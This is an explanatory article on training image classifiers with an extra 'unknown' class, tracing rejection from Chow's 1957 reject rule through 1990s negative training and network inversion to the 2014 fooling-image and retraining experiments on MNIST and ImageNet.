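# Training image classifiers with an explicit "unknown" class, and why fooling images get past it

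## How an image classifier can answer "none of these"

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of K categories, called the known classes. Its developers label example images with these classes and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights.

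A classifier makes mistakes when a picture shows something that is not on its list of classes. A network trained to separate cats from dogs will still output "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separated the cats from the dogs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which a patient has a disease that nobody had seen when the diagnosis system was trained, and the system classifies it as a familiar one.

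One remedy is to give the network an extra output that means "none of the known classes" and train that output on examples of unwanted pictures. This output is the unknown class, which papers also call a background, garbage, rubbish, null or outlier class. Images from a different source than those of the known classes are called out-of-distribution inputs.

Much of the research uses three collections of images. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, so K is 10. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The widely used 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including baseball and hammerhead shark.

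### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each known class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

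Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log p_y for an image whose label is class y. The penalty is zero when the network gives the right class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Its slope is p_y − 1 for the right class's logit and pₖ for each of the others. Each training step therefore pushes the right logit up and the wrong ones down, with less force as p_y nears 1. Every training image carries one of the K labels, so training never includes a case in which all K answers are wrong.

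A softmax over K classes assigns no probability to "none of these". The K probabilities sum to one, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the confidence of a cat-dog network is never below 0.5. The closest it can come to "none" is an even spread over the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain that an even spread is rare because the exponential grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. For example, a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

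Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, suppose a network with three known classes produces logits of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 for an image. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which sum to 10.14, so the top class gets a probability of 0.73. Another image produces logits of −4, −5.5 and −5.9. All three are 6 lower, which might be read as weak evidence for every known class, but the top class still gets 0.73. If the top class is correct, the cross-entropy penalty is also the same for both images, about 0.32.

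The lost level can help identify unfamiliar images. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared a CIFAR-10 image with a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The network's confidence was nearly the same for both, at 1.0 and 0.99. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, which keeps the level, was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the house number. They then set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones got through. Averaged over six test collections, 51% got through when they thresholded confidence and 33%, which is still a lot, when they thresholded the level.

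### Refusing below a threshold

The simplest way to make an ordinary classifier reject images is threshold rejection, which means choosing a confidence value and rejecting any prediction below it. This needs no extra output and no retraining, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods to improve on.

A network's score here is the chance that it gives a random familiar image higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. A CIFAR-10 network scored 95% against photographs of scenes. An MNIST network scored 85% against typeface characters, even though its average confidence on those characters was 92%. The confidence figure is therefore misleading at face value, but ranking images by confidence is often usable.

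The ranking is much worse on harder data. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, again setting thresholds that kept 95% of familiar images. Confidence and similar scores computed from the logits let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

The likely reason is that confidence measures how clearly one known class beats the others, not whether any of them fits. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) describe thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. A network can be uncertain about a sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even though it is a digit, while the cat-dog network may confidently misclassify the airplane. Chow's classical result supports thresholds, but as *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) notes, it shows that they minimise risk in the closed setting,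 where every input belongs to some known class.

### Adding an output for "none"

The simplest extra output is a constant. Give the three-class network a fourth logit that always equals 0 and apply softmax to all four:

| Known logits | Confidence without the extra output | Confidence with it | Probability of "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| −4, −5.5, −5.9 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

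Because the constant is fixed, the overall level of the other logits now affects the probabilities. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) traces this method to Matan and colleagues, who built digit readers in the early 1990s. The constant has to suit the network. For the pair of images from Liu and colleagues, a constant of 0 would give "none" a probability below 0.001 for both, while a constant of 9 would give it about 0.10 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.87 for the house number.

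A trained unknown class replaces the constant with a logit that the network computes from the image, as it does for every other class. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, give the recipe in its plainest form. They collect outlier data, meaning images that represent everything unknown, and label all of them K+1. For their CIFAR experiments they used 100,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection. They then train with ordinary cross-entropy, which adds two averages together:

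loss = average of −log p_y over the known images + average of −log p_(K+1) over the outlier data

In use, the classifier rejects an image when p_(K+1) reaches a threshold chosen to suit the risk. The training penalty is appealing in large part because it adds no settings to tune.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what such a network would compute if training succeeded perfectly. Write p(x | known) for how common an image x is among the known images and p(x | outlier) for how common it is in the outlier data, and let a and b be the shares of the two in the mixture. The ideal unknown output is then

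p_(K+1)(x) = b · p(x | outlier) / [a · p(x | known) + b · p(x | outlier)]

Developers can use this network's outputs to compute an acceptance score in two natural ways. They can take the total probability of the known classes, 1 − p_(K+1), or the largest single known-class probability, which also falls when probability is split between known classes. Suppose the sloppy digit gets 0.45 for "4", 0.45 for "9" and 0.10 for "none". The total is 0.90 and the largest is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the image if the score is the total and rejects it if the score is the largest. The total is the best possible score if future unwanted images come from the same source as the outlier data. The largest single probability depends less on which outlier data the developers chose.

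The method is weak on images that resemble neither the known images nor the outlier data, because the fraction in the formula is then zero over zero. Training sets no target for the unknown output on these images, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues divide unwanted images into known unknowns, the kinds available for training the unknown class, and unknown unknowns, the kinds that first appear after training. In one of their experiments, the known classes are the ten digits, the known unknowns are handwritten letters, and the unknown unknowns are characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. An unknown class trained this way works only if a network that has learned to reject letters also rejects Devanagari.

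The terms come from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns", and not all authors use them the same way. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) uses them as Dhamija and colleagues do, and adds that known unknowns need not form a meaningful category. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses "known unknowns" for a model's awareness that other classes exist, whether or not anyone has examples of them.

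For ordinary photographs, researchers mainly disagree about how well training on known unknowns carries over to other unknowns. Thulasidasan and colleagues concede that the space of unknown classes may be infinite, but report that the method often generalises well in practice. Valdenegro-Toro recommends training on outlier data only where the developers know in advance what the unwanted inputs will look like. Li and colleagues likewise found an added class effective only when the training outliers closely resembled the later ones. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Images very unlike the known classes are easy to reject, while similar ones, such as a dog breed missing from a set of cats and dogs, are easily mistaken for a known class.

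### Unfamiliar photographs, fooling images and adversarial examples

People often confuse the different kinds of input that make a classifier fail. Bendale and Boult show the differences on a single ImageNet network. The network labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball" because rocks were not among its classes, although nobody had designed the photograph to cause an error.

A fooling image is an image optimised so that a classifier assigns it to a known class with high confidence, even though people would say it belongs to none of the known classes. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), whose examples include patterns that look like television static.

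An adversarial example starts from a real image of a known class. In Bendale and Boult's example, a network labelled a photograph of a hammerhead shark "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes to its pixels. The attacker usually has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an ImageNet network's answer with ε = 0.007, which on the scale they used is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

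The right answer for both the rocks and a fooling image is "none". For the altered shark it is still "hammerhead", so answering "none" is safer than answering "scuba diver" but still wrong. There is also no limit on how much an attacker can change a fooling image, because it doesn't have to resemble an original picture. And a good rejection rate on unfamiliar photographs is an average over pictures that nobody chose for their effect on the network, whereas someone making a fooling image searches for images the network fails to reject.

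A program can run the search automatically, starting from noise or a blank picture. It computes the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would raise the score of a chosen class. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues ran this procedure until the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

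An extra output does not block this search by itself. In the worked example, the image with logits of −4, −5.5 and −5.9 had a 0.98 probability of "none". If an attacker raises all three logits by 6, to 2, 0.5 and 0.1, that probability falls to 0.09. Raising only the first logit is more efficient. Confidence in the first class is 0.88 when its logit reaches 2, and 0.99 when it reaches 5.

Training the unknown output makes its logit depend on the pixels, so an attacker who knows about it can push that logit down while pushing the chosen class's logit up. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, but even plain gradient ascent on the chosen class's probability already tends to lower the unknown logit. The slope of log p for the chosen class with respect to the unknown logit is −p_(K+1), where p_(K+1) is the probability of the unknown class, so the downward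 push is strongest when that probability is highest. Whether any image can move the logits far enough depends on the trained network. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained an MNIST network with its own fooling images as an eleventh class, and kept finding new images that fooled it.

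## 1957 to 1998: the case for rejection and the first digit readers trained on rubbish

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. The machines read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Chow extended the theory in 1970 while at IBM. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

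Printing deteriorates and scanning devices are noisy, so any reading machine sometimes gets a character wrong. An error may go unnoticed, whereas a rejected character is scanned again or sent to a person. Chow therefore treated rejection as one of the machine's possible answers, assigned a penalty to every outcome and looked for the rule with the lowest average penalty.

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. Let m be the largest class probability for an image. If the reader names that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so the average penalty for answering is 1 − m. The penalty for rejecting is c, so the best rule is to reject whenever m is below 1 − c.

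With c = 0.1, the reader should reject any image whose most probable digit has a probability below 0.9. If the probability of "4" is 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15, while rejecting has a loss of only 0.1. If the probability is 0.95, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.05, so the reader should answer. An image right at the threshold has a 0.9 chance of being read correctly, so rejecting ten such images avoids, on average, one error and gives up nine correct answers. As the threshold rises, the reader gives up more correct answers for each error it avoids, so removing the last few errors means rejecting many images it would have read correctly.

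Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate alone:

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t dR(t)

Here R(t) is the share of inputs that the reader rejects when the penalty for a rejection is t. An engineer could vary the threshold, count the rejections and calculate the errors without checking any answers.

The later paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Even perfect class probabilities don't help with an input that belongs to none of the classes.

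### Doubt between classes, and inputs from no class

Chow's 1957 design already had a rejection channel, which superficially resembles an unknown class. The channel for each character k outputs pₖF(v | k), which is how common the character is multiplied by how probable the measurements v are for it. The rejection channel outputs the sum of all these products multiplied by a constant, which is 1 − c for the costs above. The system selects the channel with the largest output.

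However, the rejection channel has no information of its own. If a smudge is a million times less probable than a normal character under every class, the rejection channel and every character channel shrink by a factor of a million, so the decision stays the same. Softmax outputs also stay the same when all the logits fall by the same amount.

One of Chow's 1970 examples shows this. It has two equally common classes and a single measurement, which follows a bell curve of the same width for each class. If the averages are 0 and 4, the standard deviation is 1 and c = 0.1, the rule rejects only measurements between about 1.45 and 2.55, where the two classes are hard to tell apart. A measurement of 40 is 36 standard deviations from the nearer average, so neither class would plausibly produce it. Yet the calculated probability of the second class differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁶⁶, so the reader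 accepts the input.

The proofs don't cover inputs that no class could produce, because Chow first removes them from the space of observations. This was a reasonable simplification for cheques. Chow suggested designing the characters and controlling the printing to make a reliable reader easier to build, but nobody can do that for handwriting on an envelope.

### Fragments and joined digits

By the late 1980s, engineers were using neural networks to read handwriting. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a system that read zip codes on US mail. It rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest.

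A postal code is a string of digits, so a program has to cut it up before a single-digit classifier can read it, a step called segmentation. When digits touch or a stroke breaks, the program may cut in the wrong place and send the classifier half a digit, or two digits joined together. None of the ten possible answers is then right, but the classifier may still give one with high confidence. For example, if a 0 is cut down the middle, the classifier might read each curved half as a 1.

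Segmentation soon became a bottleneck. Martin and Pittman (1989), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, reported a 4% error rate on digits with no rejections, close to a human judge's 3.4%. They inferred that further progress would require better segmentation. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, found it "somewhat surprising" that a very good single-character reader is not in general a good basis for reading several characters.

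Softmax can make a bad cut of a digit string score as well as a good one. A string reader can try several ways of cutting the image and keep the one whose pieces score best, but the ten probabilities for each piece sum to one whether the piece is a whole digit or a scrap. In *Multi-Digit Recognition Using A Space Displacement Neural Network*, Matan, Burges and colleagues avoided committing to cuts in the original image. They applied copies of a single-digit network across the whole string, and a separate alignment step then chose the best reading.

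### A constant for "none of the above"

Another approach was to change softmax itself. Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, a paper for a US Postal Service conference, are the source of the constant extra output from the previous section. As Dhamija and colleagues describe it, they had noticed that softmax can give a class a high score even when its logit is weak. They added one term to the denominator:

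pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(α) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The number α acts as the logit of an extra output that training does not adjust, and they interpreted this output as "none of the above".

The constant also changes what the network learns. Suppose the first class is correct for the earlier image, which had logits of −4, −5.5 and −5.9. With α = 0, the training penalty rises from 0.32 to about 4.0, so the network has to produce larger logits for this image.

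The slopes of the penalty show why. Under ordinary softmax they add up to zero across the logits, because the upward push on the right logit equals the combined downward push on the wrong ones, so training doesn't push the overall level up or down. With the constant in place, the slopes add up to −p_none, where p_none is the probability of the extra output, so training raises the overall level until the logits of familiar digits are well above α.

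That makes familiar digits score high without making fragments score low. If every training image is a digit, a network can reduce its penalty by adding the same amount to its logits for every input, which raises the logits for fragments too. To lower the logits for fragments, the developers need some examples of what the network should reject.

### Running a network backwards

Linden and Kindermann's 1989 paper *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* describes a more direct way to see what a digit reader would accept, using a gradient search through the pixels like the one in the previous section. The search starts from a random pattern and a chosen target for every output of a trained network, such as 1 for "8" and 0 for every other digit. It then changes the pixels until the outputs are close enough to the targets.

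In a newsgroup post, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) credited Williams with the first publication on network inversion, in 1986, and listed experiments on handwritten digits among the work with Kindermann. Mamier (1992) implemented the method for SNNS, a general-purpose neural network simulator.

Vasconcelos (1995), in the University of Kent doctoral thesis *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, reports that Linden and Kindermann showed a network could classify completely random-looking patterns as confidently as the best examples of a digit. Vasconcelos repeated the experiment with machine-printed and handwritten digits from British mail. For each of the ten digits, inverting the networks produced badly deformed patterns that they accepted as that digit. Coding the pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 made no visible difference.

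These were what Nguyen and colleagues named "fooling images" 25 years later. The networks and images were tiny by later standards.

### Why the networks accepted nonsense

Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in Vasconcelos's thesis didn't use it. Each digit had its own output between 0 and 1, and the ten outputs didn't have to sum to one, so a network could have rejected an image by keeping all ten low.

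These networks were multilayer perceptrons, made of layers of simple units. Each unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve, so its output is low on one side of a flat boundary and high on the other. Both sides extend to the edge of the input space. Training places these boundaries between the known classes because that reduces errors on the training images, but it doesn't push the network to build a boundary around each class.

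Vasconcelos demonstrated this with inputs of two numbers, so that every input was a point on a map. The network was trained on two clusters of points, then tested on a grid covering the map. A point counted as accepted if the network's higher output beat the other by at least 0.65. The network accepted almost every point, including those at the far edges, and rejected only a strip between the clusters. The same happened with nine classes. This closely resembles Chow's example with the two bell curves, where only inputs in the middle band are rejected.

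A multilayer perceptron can represent closed regions around its classes, but training on the known classes alone doesn't produce them, because the examples contain no information about the surrounding space.

### Training on rubbish

The obvious remedy is to supply that information. Vasconcelos also credits Linden and Kindermann with this method, called negative training, in which developers mix randomly generated patterns with the digits and teach the network to reject them. They can do this by adding an extra output, which is an unknown class in the sense used here, or by training all the ordinary outputs to stay low.

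Smieja and Mühlenbein proposed the same idea in 1992. They also described a "dog-paw test", in which a dog steps on the drawing board of an unattended pen-operated digit reader. The reader should reject the paw, but many networks of the time would have given an unpredictable answer. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) then applied negative training to handwritten digits, and its title gave the unwanted images a lasting name, "rubbish".

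Negative training worked very well on the two-dimensional map, where Vasconcelos surrounded the clusters with points to reject and the network learned closed regions. The space of real images is far larger. The digit images in the thesis had 16 by 24 black or white pixels, which allows 2³⁸⁴ different images, or more than 10¹¹⁵. Random examples can sample only a tiny part of that space, and they look nothing like a letter or a paw.

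Vasconcelos measured how much training on random patterns helped by comparing two networks, each with 80 hidden units. Both learned from 1,000 handwritten digits, and one also learned to reject random patterns. Both were then tested on 2,000 new digits and 7,800 handwritten letters, which neither had seen. A network accepted an image only if its top output beat all the others by a required margin.

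| Required margin | Ordinary network: digits read correctly | Ordinary network: letters rejected | With negative training: digits read correctly | With negative training: letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4% | 17% | 87.2% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 88.2% | 25% | 86.2% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 84.4% | 32% | 80.3% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 80.8% | 46% | 79.4% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 81.3% | 48% | 80.2% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 72.9% | 64% | 78.4% | 60% |

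At most margins, negative training raised the share of letters rejected by 5 to 16 percentage points. Part of this increase came from the network rejecting more of everything, since it also read fewer digits correctly. A fairer comparison uses settings at which the two networks read about the same share of digits. The ordinary network read 88% of digits while rejecting 25% of letters, and the negatively trained one read 87% while rejecting 28%, a gain of only 3 points. When both networks read around 80% of digits, the gain ranged from nothing to 10 points, depending on the pair of settings. These were Vasconcelos's best results with the method.

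With the margin at 0.25, one ordinary network accepted 288 of the 300 handwritten O's as zeros and 261 of the 300 Z's as twos. The test was hard because nobody can tell a handwritten O from a zero without context, so no method could have rejected all the letters. In this early test of whether training on one kind of unknown carries over to another, unseen kind, training on random patterns helped networks reject letters only weakly and unevenly.

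### Inverting the network again

Vasconcelos also ran inversion on a network after negative training. The patterns the network accepted looked somewhat more like digits than before but were still too indistinct to identify clearly. Training it to reject random patterns had therefore not removed the false digits that a deliberate search could find.

This comes close to the 2014 experiments, in which Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network on its own fooling images. Vasconcelos used random patterns, generated without regard to the network's weaknesses, while an inverted image is a pattern that the network has just accepted.

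Linden and Kindermann had seen that inverted images could be used for training. In the 1992 post, Linden recalled that their paper had pointed out how easily inversion produces counterexamples. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundaries between classes. Linden reported no experiment that did this, and according to Vasconcelos, their negative training used random patterns. It is unclear whether they ever retrained a network on its inverted images.

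Linden expected the counterexamples to lie very near the class boundaries. This makes sense if the search stops as soon as the network accepts the pattern. But if the accepted region extends as far as it did on Vasconcelos's maps, moving its edge to exclude a few counterexamples removes very little of it.

### What researchers believed by the late 1990s

By the mid-1990s, specialists understood that a multilayer perceptron could confidently accept an input unlike anything in its training data, and they had a name for the subject, novelty detection. They disagreed about whether to train on examples of rubbish. Vasconcelos considered training on rubbish unreliable because developers rarely know in advance what spurious inputs a network will receive, and argued that a practical remedy should use only examples of the known classes.

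The guard units that Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset introduced in 1993 follow this principle. They work alongside the ordinary network, and each stores a blend of the training images of one class. The network still chooses the digit, but the guard units reject an image that isn't similar enough to the stored blend. *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* (Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1995) compared negative training with two redesigned perceptrons, one with bell-shaped response curves instead of S-shaped ones and the other with direct connections from the pixels to the outputs. The paper also tested radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored centres.

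Other researchers, including Bishop in 1994, estimated how common each kind of input was in the training data and rejected the rare ones. This fills the gap in Chow's rule, which cancels out the overall probability of an input. Training without rubbish was not always easy, though. In 1995, Japkowicz and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct familiar inputs, expecting it to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, but they still needed negative examples to separate the two.

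Mainstream work on digit readers continued to measure rejection in Chow's sense. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared classifiers on a standard collection of handwritten digits and, where possible, reported how many digits each classifier had to reject to keep its error rate on the rest below a given level. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) also compared methods on a standard digit task in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. A test of only digits measures how well a classifier rejects doubtful digits, but not how it handles fragments, letters or inverted images.

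## 2014: fooling images and the retraining experiments

In December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images for modern networks, as Linden and Kindermann had for small digit-recognition networks. They then tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an extra class. This failed on handwritten digits but worked well on photographs against the one attack they tried.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the whole image. One was a version of LeNet, a digit reader with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. The other was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 whose top answer was wrong for 42.6% of photographs. They had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures rather than nonsense.

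### Three ways to make a fooling image

Gradient ascent needs access to the network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopped when the network reached 99.99% confidence. When they shrank the pixel values slightly at every step, the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. In the same month, Goodfellow and colleagues described a simpler method.

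The other two methods use evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of images, makes randomly altered copies and keeps the copies that score better. Most such algorithms pursue one goal at a time. Nguyen and colleagues chose MAP-Elites, which pursues all the classes at once. It keeps an archive with one place for each class, and each place holds the image with the highest confidence found so far for that class. Every step goes as follows:

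1. Pick a random image from the archive.
2. Alter a copy of it at random.
3. Run the copy through the network and read off its probability for every class.
4. Put the copy in every place where it beats the current holder.

A copy of the best "starfish" might therefore turn out to be the best "baseball", and the search can continue from there.

The two evolutionary methods differ in how they store an image. Direct encoding stores every pixel value, so a digit takes 784 numbers and a 256 by 256 colour image takes 196,608. The numbers start out random. At first each has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. The finished images look like television static.

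The indirect encoding stores each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and outputs its brightness or colour. Running the CPPN once for every position gives the whole image. Its units apply simple functions whose effects are visible in the image. For example, a bell curve applied to x makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to y repeats the pattern from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, functions and connections, so one mutation can change the entire image.

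CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, visitors chose the CPPN images they liked, and the site bred new ones from those. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of 9,758 images that visitors published between 2008 and about 2016. One line of descent runs from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. AlexNet's top label for a PicBreeder image often fitted the name its breeder had chosen, so Nguyen and colleagues had some reason to think that a network could replace the visitors and guide evolution towards images of real objects.

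### How confident the networks were

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On digits, directly encoded images reached 99.99% confidence for every class in fewer than 50 generations. The CPPN images had more strokes, and separate runs repeatedly produced similar images. Images classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 had a horizontal bar in the lower half, but none of the images looked like handwriting.

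AlexNet was harder to fool with static. It averaged its scores over ten crops of each image, half of them mirrored, so a pattern had to work in ten slightly different versions. Even so, directly encoded images reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. CPPN images did far better in a quarter as many generations.

The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence over 50,000 real photographs was 60.3%. It was 86.7% for the photographs that the network classified correctly and 33.7% for the others. The median for CPPN images, 88.11%, was therefore slightly higher than the median for correctly classified photographs. A confidence threshold of 88% would accept about half of the CPPN images and reject more than half of the photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly.

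Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many breeds, and softmax makes them compete, so an image has to score high as a Japanese spaniel without scoring high as a Blenheim spaniel. AlexNet had also trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other classes, which may have made it less prone to overfitting on them.

Many of the images fooled more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, then evolved images against one and showed them to the other. The second copy gave the same top answer as the first for 64% of the images, but both copies were at least 99% confident for only 6%. The researchers also evolved images against the average confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at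 least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

### How unrecognisable the images are

The CPPN images are not entirely "unrecognisable". Nguyen and colleagues noted that people can often see the connection between an image and its label once they know the label. For example, the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

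Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 200 people and 48 evolved images that had fooled AlexNet. Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other images, and people were able to guess which was AlexNet's. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, got a different result with static-like images made to fool AlexNet and a later network, ResNet-18. People chose which of three such images best matched a named category, and they agreed with the networks no more often than expected by chance.

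The type of image probably explains most of the difference, because CPPN patterns contain pieces of the target class and static does not. The two-label test also had no "none of these" option. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a pattern of rings may still say that the picture shows neither, which is the answer an unknown class is meant to provide.

### Retraining on digits

The proposed cure was an unknown class made from the fooling images themselves. Nguyen and colleagues used only CPPN images for it:

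1. Train network 1 on the n known classes.
2. Evolve images that network 1 assigns to those classes with high confidence.
3. Put these images in a new class, n+1, and train network 2 on the enlarged collection.
4. Evolve new images against network 2.
5. Add them to the same extra class, train network 3, and repeat.

The fresh attack in step 4 is essential because many fooling images lose some of their effect on any network with different weights, even one without an extra class. Testing network 2 on the old images would therefore make the retraining look more effective than it is.

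For MNIST, the extra class started with 6,000 training images, about as many as each digit has. They came from 300 evolutionary runs, with half from the first generation and half from the last, so many of them were early sketches rather than finished fooling images. Each later round added 1,000 more. The supplementary material gives the results for all 15 networks:

| Network | Fooling images in training | Error on real digits | Median confidence of newly evolved images |
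|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.87% | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96% | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 0.86% | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 0.94% | 99.48% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 0.93% | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.98% | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 0.90% | 99.93% |
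| 14 | 18,000 | 0.96% | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

Retraining barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits, since every network misclassified between 83 and 101 of the 10,000 test images. It also gave almost no protection against fooling images. By the end, they made up about a quarter of the training set, yet a new search still produced images that the network labeled as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. A confidence of 99.15% in one digit leaves at most 0.85% for the unknown class.

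The median dropped to 72.52% for network 4 and 76.13% for network 7. Both times it recovered in the next round, even though the next network had trained on more fooling images. Each round had only one network, so the dips may be due to chance.

The networks did learn the images they were given. The supplementary material reports error rates on a test set that includes fooling images held back from training. Network 15 misclassified 0.79% of all 12,300 test images, or about 97. Of those, 95 were real digits, so it got only about 2 of the 2,300 held-back fooling images wrong. An engineer who tested the unknown class only on stored images would have judged it nearly perfect, because its failure showed up only when someone ran the search for fooling images again.

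### Retraining on photographs

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class of 9,000 images that had fooled AlexNet and trained a new network, which took about ten days. They then evolved CPPN images against it for 5,000 generations, as before. Median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% with the original network to 11.7% with the new one, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

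The fooling class was roughly seven times as large as an ordinary ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 training images. Without this imbalance, training on fooling images did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, making the fooling class larger than the others didn't help.

Part of the effect follows from the formula for an ideal unknown output. If the outliers' share of the training mixture grows sevenfold and remains small, the odds of "none" against the known classes also grow about sevenfold. This adds about 1.9 to the unknown logit, which a thorough search could probably overcome. But a class seven times as large also contains more examples to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

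Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining helped on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. A photograph has texture, shading and clutter that a small CPPN rarely produces, whereas a digit is a few strokes on a plain background.

They tested what the retrained network had learned from the new class by showing it 70 recognisable images from PicBreeder, of a kind it had never seen. It put 45 of them (64%) in the class of CPPN images. The network had therefore learned something general about CPPN images, which helps to explain why new ones were less able to fool it.

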